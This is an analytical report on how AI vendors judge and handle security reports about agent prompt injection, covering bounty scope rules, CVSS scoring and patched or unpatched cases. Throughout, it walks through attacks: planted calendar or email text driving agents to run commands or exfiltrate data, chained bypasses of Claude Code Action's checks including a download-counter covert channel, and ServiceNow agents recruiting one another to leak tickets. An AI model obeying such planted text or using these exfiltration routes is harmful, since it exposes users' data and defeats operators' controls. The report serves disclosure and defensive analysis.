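Severity is fairly easy to judge. Running a stranger's program on the victim's computer is a privileged action on someone else's behalf, so it would be Critical or Important under the AI bug bar, depending on whether asking Claude about the calendar counts as user interaction. Microsoft doesn't specify in its criteria which ratings warrant an update, but these are the two highest.

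The boundary question is harder, and the outcome depends on it. Anthropic does not appear to have promised any separation between connectors. Under Microsoft's rule that a boundary has to be named, the answer would be no, and LayerX's report would go onto the list of ideas for a later version.

LayerX could contest that in at least three ways:

- **The purpose of an existing boundary.** Microsoft asks about a boundary's "goal or intent", and the goal of the Windows network boundary is that an unauthorised machine elsewhere cannot tamper with code or data on the customer's device. A stranger who runs a program by sending an invitation has done roughly that. Anthropic could answer that the user authorised both of the tools involved.
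- **An implied promise.** The Windows bug bar has a category called security assurances, for protections that customers expect because the vendor has told them, "explicitly or implicitly", that they can rely on them. Anthropic had advertised desktop extensions as suitable for everyone and promised to review them. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, an aggregator's summary of a news article, says they were also marketed as sandboxed. That would be a much clearer promise, but Anthropic's installation pages do not mention a sandbox. Microsoft also rates failures of this kind only Moderate.
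- **The approval prompt.** Claude Desktop's prompt could itself be the boundary, much as Administrator Protection requires a prompt before a program gets administrator rights. That would help LayerX only if the app had failed to ask when it should have, and LayerX offers no evidence that it did.

The implied promise seems the best of the three, though it supports clearer warnings or a new default more than an emergency patch.

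The AI bug bar could give a different result from the Windows criteria because it defines prompt injection by its security impact, whether or not anyone had named a boundary. A vendor that used only the bug bar would probably have to accept LayerX's report, unless it could show that running the command was an intended result.

### The threat-model argument

Anthropic defended its decision in a few sentences, but there is a fuller argument for it. A tool for running commands is useful because it can do almost anything the user can. Someone who installs it and tells the app to stop asking for permission has chosen to let Claude run commands unsupervised, and no vendor can promise that Claude will run only good ones. Microsoft reasons similarly about administrators. They control the device's security and can switch off its protections, so Microsoft does not promise to protect the core of the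 system from them.

A threat model also has to exclude some threats. Nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection, so a vendor that promised to stop outside text from influencing commands might be unable to do so. Users who believed the promise might connect more dangerous tools than they otherwise would. Microsoft had this worry in 2009, when it said it did not want to create an expectation of security "that is not there".

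If a vendor says plainly that there is no boundary, people can take their own precautions. Anthropic has said so about computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate the user's applications. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic's warning that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

The vendor draws the security boundary, so it can leave out the attacks that would be most expensive to prevent. Later reports of those attacks are then out of scope. Researchers may also leave problems outside the boundary unreported. The Project Zero researcher had known for years about a potential way round UAC but saw "no point reporting it", because UAC was not a boundary. The bypass became practical to exploit only when Microsoft built Administrator Protection on the same foundations.

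A vendor that publishes its boundaries before reports arrive has less room to redraw them to exclude an awkward complaint, because outsiders can check whether it is applying an existing rule. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic as referring to its "current" threat model, which suggests that the boundaries could change.

The comparison with UAC also supports LayerX on one point. DeVaan's main defence was that malicious software would already have to be on the computer, and Microsoft said it would take very seriously any way of getting code onto a machine and running it without consent. LayerX's attack gets code onto the machine, so by Microsoft's 2009 reasoning it would be a vulnerability unless the user had consented. The only consent is a click on "Allow always" that may have happened weeks earlier.

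Anthropic's argument is convincing when the user is a developer who set up both tools and understood what each could do with the other's output. It is much weaker for the non-developers whom Anthropic had encouraged to install extensions.

### Why a severity score does not settle the matter

LayerX relied heavily on its score of 10, which Paz based on versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. The separate calculation below uses version 3.1 and assumes the worst on every metric except user interaction. It assumes that the attacker works over the network, needs no account and faces no special obstacles, and that the victim completely loses the secrecy, integrity and availability of their data. It also assumes that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls a change of scope.

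*I* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ ≈ 0.915

Impact = 7.52 × (*I* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*I* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*

Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

*u* is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act, so exploitability is about 3.89 or 2.84. Without user interaction, the formula gives 1.08 × 9.93 ≈ 10.7, which is capped at 10.0. With user interaction, it gives 1.08 × 8.88 ≈ 9.59, which rounds up to 9.6.

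If the scope does not change, impact is 6.42 × *I* ≈ 5.87 and the factor of 1.08 disappears. That gives four possible scores:

| | No user interaction | User interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Scope changes | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Scope does not change | 9.8 | 8.8 |

The right-hand column seems fairer, because the victim in LayerX's attack has to ask Claude about the calendar. The row depends on scope, which changes when a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. Anthropic says that extensions operate within the user's own environment and with the user's permissions. On that view there is only one authority, and the score is 8.8. LayerX describes "trust boundary violations", which fits the upper row and a score of 9.6. To choose between the two scores, the scorer has to take a side in the companies' disagreement about that boundary.

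A CVSS score of 8.8 is high, but the formula doesn't account for what the vendor promised, what the user agreed to, or how many people have both tools installed. CVSS measures how severe a vulnerability is after someone has decided that it is one. An administrator who erases a disk causes as much damage as many attackers do, yet Microsoft says in its Windows bug bar that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition". The Semantic Kernel flaw and the calendar attack have nearly the same severity, but Microsoft patched the first and Anthropic declined to patch the second. The companies may have different policies, but it also mattered that Microsoft had a specific mistake in its code to correct.

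### What a vendor weighs, and how it can go wrong

Formal tests leave a vendor much discretion. It also has to consider what it promised, who is harmed, what the user agreed to, whether a fix exists, what the fix would break, and which other reports it would have to accept if it accepted this one. Each of these considerations can lead the vendor to the wrong answer.

A vendor most clearly owes a patch when a promised boundary fails, because customers can rely on that promise when they plan. But people also rely on protections that nobody promised. According to Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features*, Mark Russinovich, a technical fellow at Microsoft, said that even colleagues who worked in security believed UAC came with guarantees and were visibly disturbed to learn otherwise. Ordinary users are unlikely to have understood it better. The official list can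 also omit a boundary that the vendor describes elsewhere. A January 2026 copy of Microsoft's criteria does not list Administrator Protection as a boundary, although Microsoft's documentation for the feature, *Administrator protection*, describes it as one.

It is sensible to filter reports by whether the behaviour harms other people. In 2023 Microsoft put manipulated responses out of scope if only the attacker saw them, so its security team does not have to investigate every case of a user tricking a chatbot into being rude to them. For agents, though, this filter can exclude serious damage that involves no attacker. If an agent misunderstands a request and deletes its user's photographs, only the user is harmed. A security team may have no category for that report, even if hundreds of people have lost files the same way.

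User opt-in matters because people should be able to take risks with their own computers, but they haven't always chosen the settings they use. DeVaan correctly pointed out that the complaints about Windows 7 did not apply to people who had set UAC to "Always Notify", but Project Zero notes that few people change the default. Similarly, Anthropic lets an organisation's owner restrict staff to an approved list of desktop extensions, but the restriction is off until the owner turns it on. A company whose staff can install every extension in the directory may never have decided to allow that.

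A vendor can justify a change more easily when a fix is available, but ease of repair has little to do with whether a behaviour is a defect. Microsoft quickly agreed to add a confirmation prompt to the UAC settings, which most people would see once or never. The shared account behind many of the other bypasses was a deeper problem, and Microsoft shipped a replacement only with Administrator Protection, well over a decade later. A vendor that judges defects by ease of repair may close the gap that bloggers are writing about and leave the one that malware uses. It may also conclude that prompt injection is not a defect because nobody can fix it.

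Lost function matters to users, and vendors can often measure its effect. Before choosing the Windows 7 default, Microsoft gave two groups of ordinary users different User Account Control (UAC) settings. It found that people became irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about one session in 7 with the strict setting and one in 24 with the looser one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often malware got onto the two groups' computers.

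But the harm from weakening a protection can appear much later than the benefit. The trial used an early build of Windows 7 that few people had. A commenter on Microsoft's follow-up post objected that attackers would first have to write malware for the new settings, and would probably wait until Windows 7 was widespread. Project Zero's account of how malware now uses UAC bypasses suggests that the commenter was right to worry. An agent vendor that tests a looser default for a few weeks could make the same mistake, because users would save clicks immediately but most attacks would come after the test ended.

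Vendors are probably cautious in large part because accepting one report sets a precedent. If Anthropic accepted that calendar text reaching a command tool was a vulnerability, researchers could send it a similar report for every pair of tools in which one reads outside text and the other acts. An agent with four reading tools and three acting ones has twelve such paths. A vendor may therefore refuse a useful change that is easy to make, because accepting it would commit the vendor to treating every similar path as a vulnerability.

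Microsoft avoided that problem in 2009 by making an exception only for the UAC setting, because anyone who controlled that setting could silence all later warnings. In the same post, it repeated that it would not count other reports as vulnerabilities if the attack began with code already running on the machine. Anthropic could make a similar exception for tools that run commands by requiring fresh approval whenever outside text had entered the conversation. That would cover the four most dangerous of the twelve paths without conceding that the other eight are defects.

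## What disclosure and bounty rules accept or exclude

Vendors publish rules about which flaws researchers may report and which ones earn money, and they use these rules to decide many cases before anyone considers whether the behaviour is a defect. In a vulnerability disclosure programme, the vendor tells researchers how to report flaws and often promises not to sue people who follow the rules. In a bug bounty programme, the vendor also pays researchers for flaws that qualify.

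### From a report to a fix or a closed ticket

A report usually goes through four stages:

1. The researcher sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the flaw, often with a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration of the attack.
2. The vendor's triage staff check whether the report is in scope, whether someone else sent it first, and whether they can reproduce it. If it fails one of these checks, they normally close the ticket.
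3. The vendor rates the severity and decides whether to change the product.
4. The vendor decides whether to pay the researcher, obtain a CVE identifier, and publish an advisory, which is a notice telling customers what is wrong and what to do.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but keeps "sole discretion" over whether a vulnerability exists.

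A vendor can pay for a report without telling its customers about the flaw. The researcher Aonan Guan found that Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed code changes on GitHub, followed instructions planted in the title of a change and posted secret access keys in a public comment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Guan reported this in October 2025. Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and added to the security section of its documentation. It did not issue a CVE identifier or an advisory.

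Anthropic's $100 payment to Guan was very low for a flaw rated 9.4. The bug bounty rules the company published on 7 May 2026 may explain the amount, because they set a $100 reward for reports that lead it to document a risk. If the same rule applied in November 2025, Anthropic may have paid Guan for prompting a change to its documentation.

Guan found similar flaws in agents from Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. GitHub at first dismissed his report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but paid him $500 in March 2026.

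### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published rules of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's policy on its own site, on three bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report flaws.

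One study found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks.

The researchers divided what those 48 vendors had written about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team also traced 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and August 2025.

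The study sorts the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | State which AI reports they accept, or offer a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept reports, but have not updated their own policies to cover AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no reporting channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name for the last group, since most of its members have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Vendors may also fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, has no mention of them in its policy but has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

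The figures for particular attacks are easy to misread. The study reports that prompt injection is in scope 71% of the time, jailbreaking 27% and hallucination 17%. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own content rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) These are shares of the times that policies mention each attack, not shares of the 264 vendors:

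| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

For hallucination, the paper gives 17% in its introduction and 14% in its results. The 14% matches the counts of one acceptance and six refusals. The 17% is probably a slip that came from dividing the one acceptance by the six refusals instead of by all seven.

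Ten vendors accepted reports of prompt injection, so at most 4% of the 264 explicitly welcomed them. The 71% would fall to 64% if just one of those ten changed its policy.

The first row of the table describes what an attacker achieves, and the second describes how. One attack can fit both rows. If planted text makes an agent reveal another customer's files, the researcher could report either a prompt injection or unauthorised access to data, and every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. Piao and colleagues argue that a vendor should pay for a leak of user data whichever technique caused it, and Microsoft's AI bug bar takes the same approach. A researcher is therefore likely to do better by opening the report with the harm.

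Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws because the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the results were hard to reproduce, and two because they could not patch the flaws. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". This explanation is more candid than calling a behaviour expected, because GitHub admits that users bear some risk in return for the convenience.

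### What Google meant by an inherent risk

The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google distinguishes security vulnerabilities, where a loophole "requires a fix", from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". In one of its examples, a social app lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. A spammer who can look up unlimited contacts could use this feature to build a large database of targets. A quota on lookups would limit the abuse without removing the feature.

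Piao and colleagues present the phrase as a reason vendors give for excluding harmful content. They also say that it and a similar remark by OpenAI suggest vendors ship products they know they can never fix, or at least not directly. This seems unfair to Google, which used the phrase to introduce a programme that paid up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks. Google argued that such features need protection against large-scale exploitation. Its definition covers all kinds of products, including Google Maps, where fake reviews can distort a business's rating.

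The category fits tool chaining well, because a vendor can make chaining harder for outsiders to exploit without removing it, for example by letting standing permissions expire. Anthropic's bounty rules have no such category. They cover flaws in "infrastructure and code" and exclude problems with "model content and responses". LayerX's calendar attack fits neither description well, because both tools worked as intended and the harm came from a command rather than anything Claude wrote to the user.

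### The rules of four vendors

Since the Edinburgh study, Google and OpenAI have opened programmes that cover agents. Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The table compares these with Anthropic's rules from May 2026 and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, which covers the consumer version of Copilot.

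| Vendor | What qualifies | Harm or proof required | What the vendor excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Harm to a victim, with rewards that depend on the type of harm and the product | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent into a harmful action or a data leak | The attack works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
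| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and some effects of settings the user chose |
| Microsoft | Flaws rated Moderate or higher | Reproducible on the latest version, with a demonstrable effect on customers | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of Copilot's hidden instructions, content problems |

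Google's AI bounty program accepts prompt injections that make an agent do harm, although SecurityWeek says Google excludes prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two of Google's own examples of qualifying attacks. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app, can earn up to $20,000.

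The same attack on an agent may work on one attempt and fail on the next, which rarely happens with ordinary software. OpenAI's 50% rule addresses this problem by making it easier for triage staff to confirm a report and later check whether a change has helped. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet if 10,000 people's agents read the planted text, it would succeed against about 1,000 of them.

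The result also depends on how many times triage staff try the attack, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify. If they tried it five times and accepted it when it worked at least three times, they would reject an attack with a true success rate of 60% about 32% of the time, and accept one with a true rate of 40% equally often. For harmful agent actions outside its listed categories, OpenAI instead asks for "plausible and material harm", which suits rare but serious failures better.

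The vendors exclude jailbreaks from these programmes but still value them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system guarding against requests about weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI runs similar private campaigns. In these cases, the vendor chooses a specific defence for people to test.

### Known issues and the user's settings

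A vendor may pay nothing for a report that meets all the criteria if it already knows about the flaw. Google applied this exclusion to Antigravity, the programming tool it released in November 2025. Willison (2025) noted that Google's public list of known issues included data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Google said it was working on fixes, but reports of these problems did not qualify for rewards.

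The list appeared after researchers had started reporting such flaws, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. The blog's author had reported some of them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. Such a list lets customers take precautions before a fix arrives, but it also lets a vendor release a product with serious flaws and then stop paying people who find them.

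Other vendors have similar rules. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft may refuse rewards for whole categories of flaw while it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". In both cases the vendor is trying to fix the common cause instead of patching each variant, but neither company's rules limit how long this work may take.

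Google made an exception in its Antigravity list for people who had turned off automatic execution of terminal commands. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes Google asking researchers to file a report if the agent could run code with that setting off. ndevtk found that the agent could edit a project's settings file without asking, and that the editor might then run a program named in that file.

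Anthropic has a rule for almost the same behaviour. In auto-accept-edits mode, Claude Code can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then execute some of those files. Anthropic calls this "the responsibility of the user" who enabled the mode. For both companies, whether a behaviour is reportable depends on the user's setting, which is reasonable if the user understood the choice. But "accept edits" sounds much safer than "run programs", and many people who enable it may not realise that accepting edits can lead to programs being run.

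Google did patch a flaw that bypassed Antigravity's restrictive Strict Mode. According to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, the tool's file search did not properly check its input. An attacker could combine this error with the agent's permission to create files and run code. Google had a specific error to correct, and the flaw defeated a setting it had offered as protection.

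### Microsoft and John Russell

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell said he had found four vulnerabilities in Copilot, and Microsoft disagreed that they were vulnerabilities at all. HackingPassion describes three kinds of finding:

- Prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer.
- A user could upload a forbidden type of file by first encoding it as base64, a way of writing any file as plain text.
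- A user could run commands in Copilot's sandbox.

TecnetOne adds that the first worked through both direct and indirect injection, which may be how Russell arrived at four.

Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet relaying a report by BleepingComputer, Microsoft said it had assessed the findings against its published criteria. It explained that a report can be out of scope if nothing crossed a security boundary, the effects stayed within the reporter's own environment, or the exposed information was not sensitive enough.

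BleepingComputer concluded that the researchers and Microsoft were defining "vulnerability" differently. The researchers count any behaviour that creates a risk, while Microsoft counts only behaviour that clearly breaks a security boundary.

The researchers' definition is too broad to guide a vendor, because almost any useful agent creates some risk and would count as one large vulnerability. The weakness of Microsoft's definition is that Microsoft decides where the boundaries are.

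On these findings, Microsoft seems to have the better case. Someone who uploads a forbidden file to their own session, or runs commands in a sandbox that holds nobody else's data, hasn't harmed anyone else. That would change if the commands could escape the sandbox, or if the upload rule protected a system that customers share. Microsoft's bounty rules also explicitly exclude leaks of the system prompt. The revision history shows no change to the exclusions after September 2025, so Russell could have anticipated that part of the answer.

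At least one researcher, taking a position between the two, thought the findings were vulnerabilities caused by poor input validation but considered it inappropriate to demand a fix for each individual case.

About a week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft released a patch for an attack called Reprompt. According to HackingPassion, a single click by the victim let an attacker extract the victim's conversation history, the names of recently opened files and other data from the victim's Microsoft account. Microsoft's criteria covered the attack because the victim was clearly someone other than the attacker.

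### What bounties encourage

Bounties pay for individual flaws, which suits mistakes in code better than risks in a design. Under Anthropic's rules, several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single reward. If a researcher showed that outside text could cause harm through a dozen pairs of tools, Anthropic could treat them as one issue and pay once. This is fair, since researchers would otherwise split each finding into as many reports as they could. But once the vendor calls the cause a known issue, researchers earn nothing for showing how serious it is.

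A researcher in that position can still publish. A security company may gain more from publicity than from the reward, which gives it a reason to choose a high severity score. LayerX may have had this incentive when it gave the calendar attack a 10, though that doesn't make its technical findings wrong.

The limits on scope probably discourage researchers more than low pay for AI flaws does. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

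Vendors have a good reason for those limits, because triage takes time even when a report is worthless. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards in May 2026 after AI tools caused a surge in reports, many of them poor or about flaws that were impossible to exploit. Google now gives more weight to quality and real-world impact. Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI, and Microsoft pays a tenth of the usual reward for an incomplete report.

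Those reports concerned ordinary software. A programme that accepted every prompt injection would attract even more reports, since anyone who can write an email can attempt one. Triage staff would have to run each attack several times, and blocking one wording would leave many others available. OpenAI once made this argument against including model safety problems in its bounty, saying they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Its newer programme avoids much of this volume by requiring reports to show a hijacked agent and a concrete harm.

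Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the button records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to retrain the model. These reports are probably more useful to those teams than separate bounty reports. But outsiders can't see how many people reported a problem or whether Google acted on it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track such problems and share the data with researchers.

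### What customers miss without a CVE identifier

Companies often use scanners that compare their installed software with a list of CVE entries. If a vendor fixes a flaw without requesting a CVE identifier, these scanners can't flag the vulnerable version. This matters particularly for tools like the ones Guan attacked, because developers often pin them to an exact version so that updates can't change them unexpectedly. Pinning is normally sensible, but a customer who has pinned a vulnerable version won't receive the fix. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan says he knows "for sure" that some users are in this position.

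The Next Web attributes the vendors' silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. This only partly excuses the silence, because the existing CVE system evidently works when a later version of a product fixes the flaw. The same article mentions three CVE identifiers for flaws in an Anthropic MCP server, and Microsoft obtained one for Semantic Kernel. By August 2026, Anthropic had also released several patches and a CVE identifier for a prompt injection flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026).

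A CVE entry works less well for behaviour that the vendor considers intended and does not change. An entry for the calendar attack could not have told customers which version to install. It would have flagged every copy of Claude Desktop, including those with no tool for running commands, and administrators might soon have learned to ignore it. A vendor could instead publish an advisory naming the risky combination of tools and the settings that prevent it. An administrator could then search for staff who had both and block one of the tools.

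Without a CVE identifier or an advisory, customers have to find the warning themselves. The text Anthropic added to its documentation after Guan's report could help people about to install the tool, but those who already had it were unlikely to read that page again.

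## What vendors did in documented cases

Vendors have patched some flaws in agents within days and declined to patch others, which they considered intended behaviour. Most of the patched flaws let an attacker bypass a restriction that the vendor or the customer had set. When vendors declined to patch, they usually cited something a user or developer had agreed to earlier. Several cases don't fit this pattern.

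### Flaws that vendors patched

Aim Security's research team disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, chats and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the email's instructions, and put confidential text into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the text outside the company when it requested the image.

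Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and assigned it CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected.

Almost every consideration favoured a patch in this case. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its limits on outgoing links and images, and the employee had not chosen a risky setting. Microsoft could also close this route without removing anything people used Copilot for, although doing so did not solve prompt injection in general.

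Anthropic needed several attempts to fix Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub when, for example, someone files a problem report. Nobody is there to approve each step, and the machine that runs the agent often holds secret keys. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the copy that Anthropic uses for its own Claude Code project, with its default settings. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three flaws that Meged found, each after Anthropic had patched the one before:

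1. Anthropic put commands through 23 checks. The checks treated part of one command as harmless text, but the program that received the command read that part as the location of another program to run.
2. Anthropic took away the agent's access to the command line. Meged then extracted secrets through commands for reading data, which the harness approved automatically.
3. Finally, he used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent could fetch files there without asking, and the pattern of downloads could encode a secret.

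OSV's *CVE-2026-54316*, an entry in a public database of flaws, lists the download-counter flaw as fixed in Claude Code 2.1.163.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says he learned from each patch where the boundary had moved, and so where to look next. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, so he doesn't consider them lazy. He blames the harness for checking that an action is safe at one stage and relying on that result later, when it may no longer hold. Reading a file is usually safe, and so is posting an answer. But if the answer appears on a public page, the two together can publish the file, which is the tool-chaining problem within a single product.

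Meged wants the harness to check again when it uses the data. This resembles a small version of information-flow control and would probably also reduce the number of tasks agents complete somewhat. Novee sells security testing and benefits from dramatic findings, but Anthropic also took these findings seriously. In its own analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, Anthropic said the exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets".

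Anthropic responded quickly to a different report it received in January 2026, the month before it declined LayerX's. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, had found a way to take over Claude Code Action that an attacker could have used to tamper with code that thousands of other projects download. Anthropic fixed the core of the problem within four days, added further protections through the spring and paid $4,800, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

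Google went further than closing a single hole in Gemini CLI, its programming agent for the command line. Its advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and describes two problems:

- **Folder trust.** When Gemini CLI ran with no person present, it trusted whatever folder it was in and loaded settings from it. A stranger who proposed a change to a project could include harmful settings.
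- **Ignored command lists.** An operator could list the few commands the agent was allowed to run. In a mode that skips approval prompts, the agent ignored the details of that list, so permission for one harmless command became permission for any command.

Google changed two behaviours of its agent in version 0.39.1. The agent had ignored a list the operator wrote to restrict it, which was a clear defect. It had also trusted folders automatically, which looks more like a design choice that saved operators a step. Operators now have to declare that they trust a folder, and the advisory warns that existing workflows will stop loading their settings until somebody updates them. Other workflows may "fail silently" because the agent now obeys the list.

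Meged told Help Net Security that Google had described the change as an "Update to the Trust Model". He prefers this to paying for one bypass after another, because Google is acknowledging that the problem is structural. Witts writes that Google redesigned the agent's entire trust model, but the advisory describes a more modest change, which mainly requires someone to decide whether to grant trust. An operator can still restore folder trust with one line of configuration, and agents can still work on text from strangers.

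Meged found a related flaw in OpenAI's Codex. An attacker could write instructions into a shared folder during one stage of a workflow, and a later stage with more privileges would load them as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

### Behaviour that vendors left in place

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide a task among themselves. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni showed how an outsider could exploit this.

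Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a ServiceNow account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He filed a ticket and, in its description, told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a ticket he couldn't open. An administrator then gave an agent a routine job that involved reading Costello's ticket. The agent recruited another agent that could edit records, and the private text appeared in Costello's ticket. AppOmni says that ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello made agents email data out and give administrator rights to a malicious account.

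The agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. David C's rule, under which an agent's privileges drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing, would have prevented the attack.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello similarly told The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni blames "misconfigurations" in its own article, although ServiceNow chose the settings. If a customer publishes two agents to the same chat channel, the agents can find each other without the customer changing any options.

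Costello thinks customers should have to opt in. He also told AdExchanger that the only real fix would be to involve a person, which would undercut the automation. In his own article, he suggests less disruptive measures. A company can put agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that edits unrelated records. It can also require approval only for tools that change records or send email. Neither measure removes the risk, but ServiceNow could have made both the default and kept most of the cooperation between agents.

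ServiceNow did quickly patch BodySnatcher, another AppOmni finding, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder knowing only their email address. The attacker had no permission to use that identity, whereas in the ticket attack an administrator had started the task. The ticket attack still leaked someone's private ticket.

Anthropic took a similar position on how MCP starts local servers. It had already declined to change this design when OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticised it publicly in April 2026. An app that uses a local server reads a command from a configuration, runs it, and exchanges messages with the program that starts. Whoever controls the configuration therefore chooses which program runs. This is harmless when the user wrote the configuration, but OX found products in which outsiders could change it, through a web form or by prompt injection,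 and ran commands on six live services.

OX Security quotes only one word of Anthropic's reply, "expected". It paraphrases the rest, saying that Anthropic considers this way of starting servers a secure default and leaves it to developers to check the input. It also says Anthropic did not object to publication. A VentureBeat article from the following month, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, still describes the behaviour as a default in MCP's specification.

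OX cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but these figures are weak evidence of danger because a copy of the software is exploitable only where an outsider can influence the configuration. OX's table of ten affected products is more useful, although two of them share a CVE identifier, probably by mistake. When OX published, three of the ten had a patch, one had a warning, and the other six were marked only "Reported". Each project had to make its own repair because Anthropic declined to change MCP.

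OX wanted Anthropic's official development kits to run only commands that appear in a declared manifest or on an approved list. The best technical reply is in the VentureBeat article, which says that sanitizing the commands would either break the use of commands to start servers or move the harmful part elsewhere. OX's own table partly supports this reply, because one of the products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and OX got round it by changing the arguments passed to one of them.

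An imperfect list would still have stopped cruder attacks, and a change to the kits could have reached many projects at once. Anthropic has a good case that this part of MCP is meant to start programs, but that argument does less to justify giving every developer the least restricted version by default.

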